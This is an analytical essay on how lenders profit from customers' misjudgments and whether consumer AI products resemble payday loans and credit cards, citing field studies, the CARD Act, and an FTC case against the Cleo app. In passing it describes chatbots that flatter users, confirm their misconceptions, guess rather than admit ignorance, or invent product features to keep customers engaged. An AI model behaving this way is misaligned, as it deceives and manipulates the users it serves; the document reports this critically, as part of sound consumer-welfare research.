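*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models a competitive market in which borrowers know every price in the contract but, when a payment is due, care less about future costs than they expected.

A simplified example shows how a lender can use this. When a payment is due, a borrower treats a cost one month away as 70 per cent of its true size, but when she signs the contract, she expects to treat it as 71 per cent. The lender lets her pay either 100 on the due date or 142 a month later. When she signs, she expects the later payment to feel like 0.71 × 142, or about 100.8, so she plans to pay on time. On the due date, it feels like 0.70 × 142, or 99.4, so she delays, and her error of one percentage point costs her 42.

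Competition does not remove the penalty. A lender that expects to collect 142 can offer a larger loan for the same planned repayment of 100, and a lender without the penalty can't match that offer. The borrower thinks credit is cheap, borrows more than she should, and then repays later than she wanted to. Lenders only break even, yet Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that, however slightly she misjudges her own behavior, she is much worse off than a borrower who predicts hers correctly.

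Telling a borrower about the penalty may not help, because she has already read it and expects never to pay it. Heidhues and Kőszegi would instead ban large penalties for small delays. At the time, most credit cards charged no interest to a customer who paid the whole bill, but charged it on every purchase if she left even $1 unpaid. Under the ban, a borrower who slightly misjudges her own behavior would lose only a little. Critics of such rules predict that lenders will lend less. Heidhues and Kőszegi agree, but think this would benefit people who had been borrowing too much.

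### When customers respond to how badly a contract treats them

Both models assume a fixed share of naive customers. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, September 2026), a theoretical paper, lets that share depend on the contract. Customers in its model can put effort into understanding their own future behavior, and they do so if the loss they would avoid outweighs the effort. The more a contract costs naive customers, the fewer customers stay naive.

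A monopolist has a reason to limit how much it exploits naive customers, because a harsher contract can leave fewer of them naive. Suppose one contract takes 10 from each naive customer and leaves 80 customers naive, while a harsher one takes 20 from each but leaves only 30 naive. The monopolist chooses the milder contract because it brings in 800 rather than 600. Balzer and Young prove that this effect can reduce exploitation but never ends it.

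Competing companies lack this restraint. Each has to offer the contract that looks best to naive customers or lose them to a rival, and a less exploitative contract that still covers the company's costs looks worse to them. Competition lowers prices, but it can also increase how much a customer loses by being naive. In some cases the extra effort people put into protecting themselves outweighs the benefit of lower prices, and customers as a whole are worse off than under a monopoly. The share of naive customers falls whenever this happens, so an observer could wrongly conclude that customers are better off.

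Balzer and Young expect competition to do more good in markets for things people tend to do too little, such as exercise, than for things they tend to do too much, such as gambling. Their model assumes that customers correctly judge how much they would gain from thinking harder, which is a strong assumption about people who don't suspect they are making a mistake.

### What payday borrowers understand

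A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. A typical fee is $15 for every $100 borrowed, which amounts to 391 per cent a year on a two-week loan. Lenders post the fee for a single loan in their stores, but borrowers followed more than 80 per cent of American payday loans in 2011 and 2012 with another within 30 days, so their fees added up.

Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether borrowers take the full cost of a payday loan into account. In 2008, at 77 stores of a national lender, they randomly chose which of four envelopes each store would use each day to hand over the cash. One showed that borrowing $300 for three months costs $270 in fees from a payday lender and $15 on a credit card. Another compared annual interest rates, and a third showed how long people usually take to repay. The fourth was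 the lender's ordinary envelope, used for comparison.

The researchers then followed the 1,441 borrowers who had agreed to take part for about four months. Those with the ordinary envelope borrowed in 54 per cent of pay periods. The envelope that added up the fees in dollars reduced that share by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11 per cent, and reduced the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, from $235. The other two envelopes had smaller and less certain effects.

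The envelope's effect suggests that not every borrower had already added up the fees, and a telephone survey of 185 participants also suggests that many had not. About 40 per cent said they didn't know what it would cost to borrow $300 for three months, and most of those who gave a figure gave the fee for a single pay period.

The effect was modest, since most borrowing continued. Bertrand and Morse saw only one lender's records, so they may have missed loans that borrowers took elsewhere, although the effect was just as large in areas with few or no competing stores. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) noted that the experiment held lenders' behavior fixed. A law requiring such envelopes would give lenders a reason to look for ways around them. The information had more effect on borrowers who reported better self-control, which would make sense if some of the others understood the costs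 but could not act on them.

Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, tested whether payday borrowers can predict if they will borrow again. In early 2019 they surveyed customers at 41 payday stores in Indiana and compared their forecasts with a state database that covers every payday lender. The 1,205 borrowers put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70 per cent on average, and 74 per cent did so. Before publishing, the researchers asked 103 experts to predict the result, and the average expert expected borrowers to be wrong by 30 percentage points.

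Less experienced borrowers, those with no more than three loans in the previous six months, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. They made up roughly a quarter of the sample. More experienced borrowers were about right on average. This is consistent with Bertrand and Morse's findings, because a borrower can know that she will borrow again in two weeks without having added up three months of fees.

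Borrowers' learning did not carry over to a new situation. Allcott and colleagues promised some borrowers $100 for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks. Borrowers expected the offer to lower their chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points, but the actual drop was only about 4. Even experienced borrowers overestimated the offer's effect.

Many borrowers also wanted to borrow less than they expected to. The researchers showed this by asking how much certain money borrowers would accept in place of the $100 offer. On average, borrowers expected to have a 70 per cent chance of borrowing without the offer and 50 per cent with it. A borrower with those expectations, no self-control problem and no dislike of risk would value the offer at about

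$100 × (1 − (0.7 + 0.5) / 2) = $40

The average borrower valued it at $52. The extra $12 suggests that borrowers would pay for help controlling their future behavior, and 54 per cent said they would "very much" like more motivation to avoid payday debt. Most of these borrowers correctly predict that they will take out another loan, and do so even though they would prefer not to.

### What happened when the United States limited card fees

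If credit card companies compete as firms do in Gabaix and Laibson's model, a limit on hidden fees should raise headline prices. In the earlier example, a limit of 10 would cut fee income from 18 to 6 per customer and raise the headline price from 82 to 94. Naive customers would pay 104 instead of 112, and informed ones would pay 94 instead of 82. The limit would move money from informed customers to naive ones, but the average payment would still be 100.

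The CARD Act of 2009 barred American banks from charging customers for exceeding their credit limit unless the customers had agreed to such fees in advance, and it generally limited a first late fee to $25. It also made banks apply payments to the debt with the highest interest rate first, which outlawed the practice Gabaix and Laibson had described at Chase. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) estimated the law's effects by comparing the two kinds of card, using monthly data on 160 million accounts at eight large banks.

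Customers with credit scores below 660 saved about $58 a year per account, or 5.3 per cent of their average balance, while those with higher scores saved about $8. Savings nationwide came to $11.9 billion a year. Banks did not make up for the lost fees by charging more interest. The estimated offset is about zero, and the data rule out one larger than 61 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Banks also did not cut credit limits. But the study covers only about two years after the law took effect, and its estimate for the number of new accounts is imprecise.

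Agarwal and colleagues point out that these savings are possible only if competition is imperfect and customers don't fully notice the fees. Under perfect competition, banks would have had no profit to absorb the loss. Before the law, customers with credit scores below 620 paid 23 per cent of their average balance in fees each year. They were the most profitable group, earning banks 7.9 per cent of balances, compared with 1.6 per cent across all customers. Competition had been too weak to make banks return that money even to informed customers as a discount. Naive customers pay too much whether competition is weak or strong, but its strength affects how much of the money banks keep and how much goes to informed customers.

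The same law required monthly bills to show how much customers would save by repaying their debt within 36 months instead of making only the minimum payments. This requirement raised the share of customers who paid at the 36-month rate by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 per cent. It saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, less than 0.5 per cent of what the fee limits saved.

People with low credit scores may still understand credit, since someone short of money may pay late knowing exactly what it costs. Research on education bears more directly on the link between understanding and price. Gabaix and Laibson cite a 2003 study by Woodward, which found that more educated borrowers pay less for their mortgages even after accounting for default risk. But education is only a rough measure of financial literacy, and it may help borrowers deal with lenders in other ways.

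### The defense of high-cost credit

A high price does not prove that borrowers have made a mistake, because small loans are expensive to provide. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2009 estimate that payday lenders' pre-tax profits were below 9 per cent, with most of their costs coming from running stores and covering defaults. Low profits would be weak evidence if lenders hid their fees, but payday lenders display them.

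Some borrowers also have no better option. Bertrand and Morse cite research in which 62 per cent of payday borrowers had been turned down for a credit card, though another study found that some borrowers had unused credit on a card they already held. For someone about to bounce a check, paying $15 to borrow $100 for two weeks is cheaper than the $30 her bank may charge, but not if she renews the loan for three months and pays about $90.

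A ban on payday loans would take them away from people who use them well. Allcott and colleagues built their estimates of borrowers' self-control and self-knowledge into a model of payday lending, and found that a ban makes borrowers worse off. With loans capped at $500, borrowers in the model still got 89 to 96 per cent of the benefit that someone with no self-control problem would get. Limits on repeat borrowing did better than a ban, and in some versions of the model they helped borrowers by pushing them to repay as quickly as they had wanted to.

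This conclusion conflicts with Heidhues and Kőszegi's view that less credit can help borrowers, mainly because the two models differ in how much uncertainty the borrower faces. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, nothing unexpected happens to her, so a lender can set the penalty at the level where a tiny misjudgment changes her decision. In the model of Allcott and colleagues, car repairs and lost shifts make repayment easier in some months and harder in others, so a small misjudgment changes her decision only occasionally. She loses a lot only if she misjudges herself badly and keeps doing so. Indiana also caps the fees on payday loans and bans late fees, which limits the penalties a lender can set.

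The defense is stronger for experienced borrowers than for newcomers, who underestimated their future borrowing by 20 points. Even if borrowers' predictions are accurate on average, some individuals may be far too optimistic. The participants were a small share of the 13,191 customers who took out loans at those stores on survey days, although they resembled the others in income and loan size. In a panel of leading economists, 33 per cent agreed that banning payday loans would make consumers better off, 25 per cent disagreed and 37 per cent were uncertain.

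### When exploitation survives competition

Companies can keep exploiting customers despite competition when enough customers misjudge a product's cost as they choose it, and would not switch to an honest company even if they learned of their mistake. This happens with a hidden fee if informed customers can spend less on avoiding the fee than they save from the discount it funds. It happens with a penalty for delay if borrowers understand the penalty but wrongly expect never to pay it. In both cases, a company that drops the fee or penalty has to raise its advertised price, so it loses customers.

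Companies also profit from a mistake only if customers take long enough to correct it or new customers keep making it. Payday borrowers find out every few weeks whether they managed without another loan, and most predict their borrowing well. Someone who takes out two or three mortgages in her life has far fewer chances to learn. Experience also becomes less useful whenever companies change their terms, as the failed forecasts about the $100 offer suggest.

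Informed customers do little to protect uninformed ones from a hidden fee. They could complain or warn people, but the fee pays for their discount, so they benefit if it stays.

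## How far consumer AI resembles those financial products

Critics of consumer AI think it can go on harming users despite competition, as some payday loans and credit cards do. A free assistant is useful immediately. The harm comes later, as wasted hours, personal data in the company's hands, lost skills or bad decisions, and none of it appears on a bill. If the harm earns the company money, the company can offer a better free product than an honest rival can. Users who understand the harm can often avoid it and keep using the free product, so they have little reason to leave.

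AI may even be harder to judge than credit. *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* (Consumer Reports, June 2026) argues that someone can at least describe a credit card agreement, however confusing it is. An AI system changes whenever the company updates it, and even the company may not fully understand its decisions. But the paper is largely about AI that banks and insurers use on their customers, for instance to set a premium or refuse a loan. Customers don't choose that AI and may not know it exists. People do choose to use ChatGPT, so user choice has a better chance of making it good for them.

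### Who misjudges AI

If AI companies profit from misunderstanding as some lenders do, their products should appeal to people who understand AI poorly. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found some support for this in seven studies. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, saw a sample of ChatGPT's writing and rated how they would use it for four assignments, from 1 (not using it at all) to 5 (submitting its work unchanged). For every ten more questions a student answered correctly, their rating was typically about half a point lower.

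Tully and colleagues think that people who don't know how AI works are more likely to find it magical when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as a sense of humor. In their last experiment, with 1,006 people, the pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need such qualities. For those tasks, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

These findings don't show that less knowledgeable users get a bad deal. A naive cardholder thinks her card is cheaper than it is. By contrast, in one of the seven studies, people who knew less about AI thought it less capable and feared it more than others did, yet they were more interested in using it.

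The findings give companies a reason to leave users uninformed, similar to a bank's reason not to disclose a hidden fee. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from marketing to people who know less about AI, and warn that explaining the technology may reduce its appeal.

The link is also weak for assistants. One of the studies surveyed 401 people about how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months and averaged their answers. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) analyzed writing assistants such as ChatGPT separately from the other four kinds, which included image generators and health apps. For those four, the estimated chance that a person had never used a tool was 50 per cent among people who knew very little about AI and 82 per cent among people who knew a great deal. For writing assistants it rose only from 27 to 35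 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The link for writing assistants became statistically significant when Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same personal traits as the original paper, so it may be real, but it is smaller and less stable than the link for the other tools.

Many people are wary of AI. When Consumer Reports surveyed 4,073 American adults in autumn 2025, 42 per cent took a negative view of the growing use of AI in financial services and 18 per cent a positive one. But noticing a mistake doesn't necessarily turn users against a product. In a survey by the personal finance company Credit Karma, most of the young Americans who had used AI for financial advice said it had helped, although more than half said they had made a poor decision or mistake as a result (Coacci, 2025, *80% of Gen Z and millennials are turning to AI*). The same person could give both answers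 if the good advice outweighed the bad, or if she blamed herself for the mistake.

### What the hidden cost is

A late fee is an amount of money listed on the customer's statement. The hidden drawbacks of AI products take more forms, and users discover them at different times.

| Hidden cost | When the user can notice it | What happens if she stops |
|---|---|---|
| Card fees or payday debt | Within weeks | She still owes the money, though a refund could make up for her loss |
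| Time | Often the same day | She loses no more time, but can't get back what she spent |
| Personal data | Possibly never | The company may keep what it has already collected |
| Dependence | When she has to manage without the product | Practice may restore the skill |
| Worse decisions | Within minutes for a wrong bus time, after decades for a bad pension choice | Some decisions are easy to reverse and others are permanent |

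The students who practiced mathematics with ChatGPT and then did worse without it could discover the harm only at the exam. The harm from sharing personal data may be the hardest to reverse, because information can remain in a trained AI model after a company deletes its own records, as Consumer Reports points out.

Hidden fees and wasted time also differ in how much they earn the company, which affects whether competition will remove them. In the hidden-fee model, every dollar that naive customers pay in fees goes toward the discount that keeps informed customers. An hour that an AI user wastes may be worth $10 to her but earn the company only a few cents.

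Suppose that an assistant has a feature that keeps people chatting for longer than they meant to. Naive users are 60 per cent of the total, and the company earns r dollars a month from each one's extra time. Informed users can avoid the feature with effort worth $2 a month. If competition makes the company spend what it earns on better service for everyone, the informed users stay when

0.6 × r > 2, or equivalently r > 3.33

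If r is $5, everyone gets $3 worth of extra service, and the informed users put up with the feature. If r is $1, the extra service is worth only 60 cents, and a rival can win the informed users with an assistant that lacks the feature. A wrong answer that earns the company nothing is even less likely to survive competition, since informed users would like the company to fix it.

The comparison with credit is therefore closest for features that make a lot of money from users' time or data, and weakest for plain mistakes. Flat subscriptions can create a similar subsidy. People who pay but rarely log in help cover the cost of serving heavy users, who have no reason to complain about the arrangement.

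### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a payday loan, a free assistant leaves no debt when someone stops using it, though she may lose saved conversations or miss a companion. A payday borrower who wants to stop still has to repay her loan, which may leave her short of money and push her to borrow again.

People also use assistants far more often than they borrow. A payday borrower who renews her loan every two weeks has 26 chances a year to learn, while someone who asks an assistant ten questions a day has more than 3,000. Frequent use helps people learn only about faults they can see. Someone who asks for pension advice every day won't discover that it is bad if nothing ever contradicts it.

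Users can also compare rival AI assistants within minutes by asking them the same question, whereas a borrower can't try two loans for the same car repair without taking on two debts. Gizmodo's *The 'AI Took My Job' to 'Payday App Took My Money' Pipeline* cites a 2025 Center for Responsible Lending report, which found that more than half of the users of apps that advance people part of their pay borrowed from several at the same time. Using several apps is more likely to deepen these people's debt than to help them find the best one.

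### Whether AI can correct its users' mistakes

Perhaps the largest difference is that an assistant can explain things, including other companies' hidden charges. A bank gains little by teaching a rival's customers about a hidden fee, but a general assistant loses nothing by explaining the fee, because it doesn't have to sell them a card. But the assistant has less reason to be frank about its own hidden drawbacks.

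AI advice about money can be sound. MIT Sloan describes a simulation of people who followed an AI system's financial advice throughout their lives. The system consistently told them to save during their working years, invest in diversified stock funds and reduce their exposure to stocks after age 45. Most of the simulated people over 30 built up meaningful savings.

Real users often start with mistaken beliefs, which an assistant may or may not challenge. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, asked people to rate their agreement with ten common investing misconceptions from −100 to 100. Each person then talked with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o about the misconception they believed most strongly. The researchers had told the chatbot to correct the misconception and given it arguments from finance professors. Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more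 than belief in a neutral statement that the same person also discussed. The change persisted in a follow-up survey of some participants ten days later.

In a second experiment, the chatbot's effect depended on its instructions. A chatbot told to correct the misconception reduced belief by 49 points compared with an unrelated task. A chatbot told only to discuss the misconception made no difference on average, but 27.6 per cent of the people who talked to it moved at least five points further toward the misconception, compared with 10.8 per cent of those who did the unrelated task. GPT-4o sometimes agreed with the misconceptions when the researchers asked about them directly, so it may have confirmed some people's errors.

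The 49-point figure may be too high because Ross and colleagues excluded 24 per cent of the people assigned to the corrective chatbot, some for straying off topic, but no more than 5 per cent of any other group. They also measured what people believed rather than what they did with their money. Newer models may challenge errors without special instructions.

The corrective chatbot had a larger effect on the views of less financially sophisticated people, partly because they found it more credible. That trust helps them if the chatbot is right, but a company could also benefit from it by having its chatbot recommend the company's own loans.

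### A money-advice app that sells cash advances

Cleo is an AI app that gives advice about money and also sells cash advances, small sums that users repay, usually on payday. According to Gizmodo, its founder once worked as a data engineer at Wonga, a British payday lender. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company. The commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleged that Cleo advertised advances of up to $250 to customers on its $5.99-a-month plan. Between about March 2023, when these advertisements began, and the time Cleo learned of the investigation, only 0.3 per cent of those who got an advance received $250, and most received less than $45. An AI scoring system helped decide how much to offer each customer, but Cleo almost never told customers the amount before they subscribed.

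Cleo also promised money "today" or "instantly". To get it that fast, a customer had to pay another $3.99 to $9.99, and even then it might not arrive until the next day. These express fees at times made up more than a third of Cleo's annual revenue. One customer complained about paying $3.99 on top of the $5.99 subscription for a $25 advance, a total of $9.98, or about 40 per cent of the advance. A payday lender would have charged $3.75 at the typical rate of $15 per $100.

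The app showed customers how little they were getting only after they had subscribed, and some then complained to the company. Under Nelson's formula for a seller's profit, a false promise can be profitable through first sales alone if they bring in enough money. Until late 2023, Cleo also stopped customers from canceling their subscription while they owed money on an advance.

The FTC announced that Cleo had agreed to pay $17 million to settle the case. The proposed order bars Cleo from misleading customers about amounts and fees, and requires it to get their consent before charging for a subscription and to offer a simple way to cancel. The FTC has since returned more than $15.8 million to customers. Refunds work well for fees, but they can't restore lost skills or wasted time.

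The case shows that an AI product can carry the same hidden charges as older forms of credit. It is weaker evidence about AI advice, because the allegations concern advertising, fees and cancellation rather than Cleo's financial advice. Still, a company that earns fees when its users run short has little incentive to help them budget. The Center for Responsible Lending found that borrowing by users of cash-advance apps doubled during their first year, though worsening finances could explain some of the increase.

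### The case for a legal floor

A legal floor is a set of minimum standards that every product must meet. Users would still choose among products by price, style and usefulness. The argument for a floor follows from the example of the honest credit card that attracts no customers. A company that drops a profitable hidden charge on its own loses customers to rivals that keep it, but if the law makes every company drop it, none is at a disadvantage.

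Consumer Reports wants binding duties of this kind for AI in financial services. Companies would have to publish accuracy figures, allow independent audits and have a person review decisions that customers dispute. Consumer Reports acknowledges that some companies, such as Chime and Cash App, already treat customers more fairly in some ways, and that fairness can help a company compete. But it argues that voluntary standards can't replace law, because the problems come from how the market works rather than from a few bad companies.

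This argument is harder to extend to all consumer AI. A regulator can put a dollar limit on a late fee but would struggle to say when an assistant agrees too much. A strict rule might make assistants less likely to give users encouragement they deserve. The cost of complying could also keep small companies out of the market, leaving users with fewer products to choose from.

American law already sets some minimum standards by prohibiting unfair and deceptive business practices. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), a study of discrimination in lending, explains the tests for both. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably and the misleading claim is material.

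Whether people can reasonably avoid an injury depends largely on whether they can recognize it and leave, so a court applying the unfairness test must consider two of the conditions that user choice needs to work. But the test gives little help to people who knowingly choose what harms them, because the law doesn't treat harm from a free and informed choice as unfair. A user who knows that her assistant flatters her and keeps it anyway would probably have no claim, even if she later regretted it. The test also doesn't require a product to be good for nearly everyone, since it can permit a practice that harms a minority if other consumers gain more.

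Federal law also bars providers of financial products from abusive practices, such as taking unreasonable advantage of a customer who reasonably relies on the company to act in her interests. Many people may come to rely on a general AI assistant in this way, but the ban doesn't cover products outside finance.

### The case for targeted rules

Others think broad rules would do more harm than good. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that lawmakers are copying ineffective social media rules. Ambrose says these rules, such as age checks for every user and outright bans, cut children off from useful products. Ambrose recommends transparency, better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns against making a scapegoat of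 sycophancy. Consumer Reports, however, considers the law's failure to address sycophancy a serious gap.

Ambrose still wants Congress to require device operating systems to offer a setting that identifies a child's account, and to require apps with age-restricted content to check for it. Ambrose also favors mandatory disclosure of paid content and clear standards for licensed professional services that use AI. Ambrose and Consumer Reports therefore disagree mostly over how much the minimum legal requirements should cover.

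The evidence from credit partly supports both positions. Allcott and colleagues estimated that a ban on payday loans would make borrowers worse off, which fits Ambrose's warning about bans. But transparency did little for credit card customers, who saved far less from the information the CARD Act added to monthly bills than from its limits on fees. If AI companies want users to understand a cost, their products could explain it in conversation when it becomes relevant, which could work better than a printed bill.

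The two sides also disagree about state regulation. States had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, and Ambrose worries that different rules in each state will complicate compliance without protecting children. Consumer Reports also dislikes the differing rules, but it wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules.

### How existing law applies to AI products

Courts have already applied older lending laws to cash-advance apps, some of which deny that they make loans. The National Consumer Law Center's *Courts Reject Claims that Payday Loan Apps Don't Offer Loans* (2026) lists rulings on 11 apps, including Cleo, from courts in seven states. The rulings treat the advances as credit under federal or state law. In August 2026, for example, a federal court in Maryland held that advances from the app EarnIn count as debt under the state's debt collection law. The center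 campaigns for consumers and chose rulings that went against the apps, so its list doesn't show how often the apps win.

Those rulings are about loans, and would apply equally to an app that used no AI. The law on what an assistant tells its users is much less settled. According to Consumer Reports, no American regulator had tested how existing rules apply to sycophancy in financial services by June 2026, though it thinks a chatbot that invents product features to keep a customer engaged may already break the rules on deception. An unfairness case would also require proof of substantial injury, which is easy to show for a $3.99 fee but much harder for a bad investment that the user might have made without the chatbot's encouragement.

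## Whether users can tell which AI products help them

If users noticed the money, time or skill they lose by using an AI product, they could stop using it, and the company would gain little by hiding the loss. Researchers can test whether users notice by asking them how much a product helped and comparing their answers with measured results. Users can choose well without knowing the size of the benefit, as long as they rank their options correctly. Those options include using no AI, so someone who overrates the AI but not her work without it may keep using it when she would do better without it.

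### Programmers who thought AI saved them time

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks from well-known open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

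The study had so few programmers that the size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR put it between 2 and 39 per cent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzes the same data with a method suited to small samples and gives a range from a saving of 0.2 per cent to a slowdown of 41.6 per cent. AI may therefore have made no difference to these programmers' speed, but even a saving of 0.2 per cent is far below the 20 per cent they thought they had saved.

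A programmer can tell within minutes whether her code runs, but not how long it would have taken to write without AI, because she does the task only once.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the returning programmers were 18 per cent faster with AI and the new ones 4 per cent faster, though both estimates are also consistent with a small slowdown. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part as they would have to do some of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates.

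These programmers believed AI saved them a fifth of their time. They were wrong in early 2025, but some of them may have been about right by the end of the year. AI had improved, and perhaps the programmers had got better at using it. They had been confident all along, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the tools were saving them time yet.

People also use AI for reasons other than speed. One programmer compared going back to working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who finds her work less tiring with AI may be right to keep using it even if it saves her no time, but her employer may be paying for it in the mistaken belief that it does.

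### Students who thought they had learned

The experiment on high-school students who practiced mathematics with ChatGPT also recorded what the students thought they had learned. In Bastani, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school attended four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without notes or computers. For practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints instead of answers. The table compares the results of the two AI groups with those of the students who had no AI, as described in Dolan (2026), *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

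| | Practice score | Exam score | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had learned as much |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No clear difference | They had done better |

Most students who used the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for the answer, which it got right 51 per cent of the time. They copied its mistakes without noticing them.

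Both groups of students overrated their chatbot, but they thought more highly of the one that gave hints, which was better for them, so they would have chosen correctly between the two. Choosing between the ordinary chatbot and the textbook, they would probably have picked the chatbot, which was the worse choice, because it took less effort and they believed they learned equally well from both.

A product can feel helpful because it removes effort that students need to make. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students mistake fluency for understanding, so they give high ratings to tutors that answer immediately and keep the conversation smooth. Other studies support a milder claim, that ratings rise while learning stays the same. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) reports that learners found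 AI feedback clearer, more satisfying and less tiring to use than feedback from educators, but learned about as much from either. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* describes a semester-long experiment in which a class that could use AI felt more efficient and confident than a class that couldn't, but did no better on supervised exams. The AI did no harm in these two cases, and students may reasonably value a more pleasant way to learn the same amount, but their ratings don't show which product teaches more.

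Ratings and results can also improve together. In a field experiment, Gallegos gave students guidance on using their course's AI assistant as a tutor before the final exam. The students then found the assistant more useful, and their exam results rose by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

### Students who judged AI correctly

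Students who have just used AI for a task can sometimes estimate its effect well. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. A week later, everyone took a test without AI, and the students who'd had access to it scored 3.9 percentage points higher. The researchers then asked each student how much difference AI had made to their score, or would have made. Students who'd had access to AI guessed 3.0 points on average, while those who had worked without it guessed 25.5.

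Using AI on the task seems to have corrected a large error, although the students without AI had probably used it for other coursework. The close match may be partly luck, because the measured gain is imprecise and many students in the AI group simply answered that AI had made no difference. An accurate average can also hide individual mistakes. Most of those who used AI had it explain things, but 9 per cent mainly had it do the work for them, and these students seemed to gain less from it. Students in the AI group still expected AI to help others by 11.2 points, so their own experience only partly changed their view of AI in general.

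### A loss that students could hardly have noticed

In October 2026, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reported much worse results from the University of Maryland. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer their students a tutor based on GPT-4o, and followed 2,379 students through the autumn 2025 semester. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor than in other sections of the same course, which would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

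Students who used the tutor were more likely than their classmates to report asking the instructor fewer questions and sending fewer messages. They noticed these changes in their habits, but that doesn't show they noticed any harm to their grades. To notice that, a student would have had to know what grade she would have received in a section without the tutor.

The harm may not have been real. Only about 15 per cent of students with access ever used the tutor, and Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such light use makes the large effects hard to believe. If the whole loss had fallen on the students who used it, each would have lost about

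0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

That would take an average student almost to the bottom of the class, yet about 40 per cent of those who used the tutor did so only once. Offering the tutor might also have affected grades without students using it, for instance by changing how instructors taught. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's provost said the study had produced no clear findings. A single student can hardly tell from her own grades whether a tutor harmed her when researchers with data on 2,379 students can't agree on whether it did harm.

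The results also do not apply to every AI tutor. Almost all the Maryland instructors left theirs in a mode that answered questions directly. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better results with tools that instructors designed for their own courses, including practice tutors that withhold the final answer.

### Guesses that look like answers

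Students eventually get a grade, but someone who asks an assistant a factual question may never find out whether the answer was right. Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, calculates the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

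Suppose two assistants each know the answers to 70 of a user's 100 questions. On the remaining 30, one guesses 59 per cent of the time and the other 4 per cent, and every guess is wrong.

| | Frequent guesser | Rare guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 1 |
| Admits it doesn't know | 12 | 29 |
| Answers the user sees | 88 | 71 |

The user doesn't know which answers are right, so she sees only the bottom two rows. The frequent guesser seems to know more, and she might well prefer it, although about one in five of its answers is wrong. Real assistants also differ in how much they know, and one that knows more has less need to guess, so the guessing rate alone doesn't determine how many wrong answers a user gets.

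She could check each answer elsewhere, but this would take away much of the reason for asking an assistant. Putting the same question to a second assistant is quicker. If the two disagree, she knows at least one is wrong, but she learns less if they agree, because different companies' models can make the same mistakes.

### How people judge financial advice

People who can't check whether advice is good may judge it by how it is written. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested this in *Trustworthy FinAInce* with 285 American adults and eight financial decisions, such as whether to pay off debt or build up savings. For each decision, they wrote the same recommendation in three styles: that of a neutral AI assistant, a professional financial planner and a member of an online forum. They also varied the stated source of the advice, which was sometimes false.

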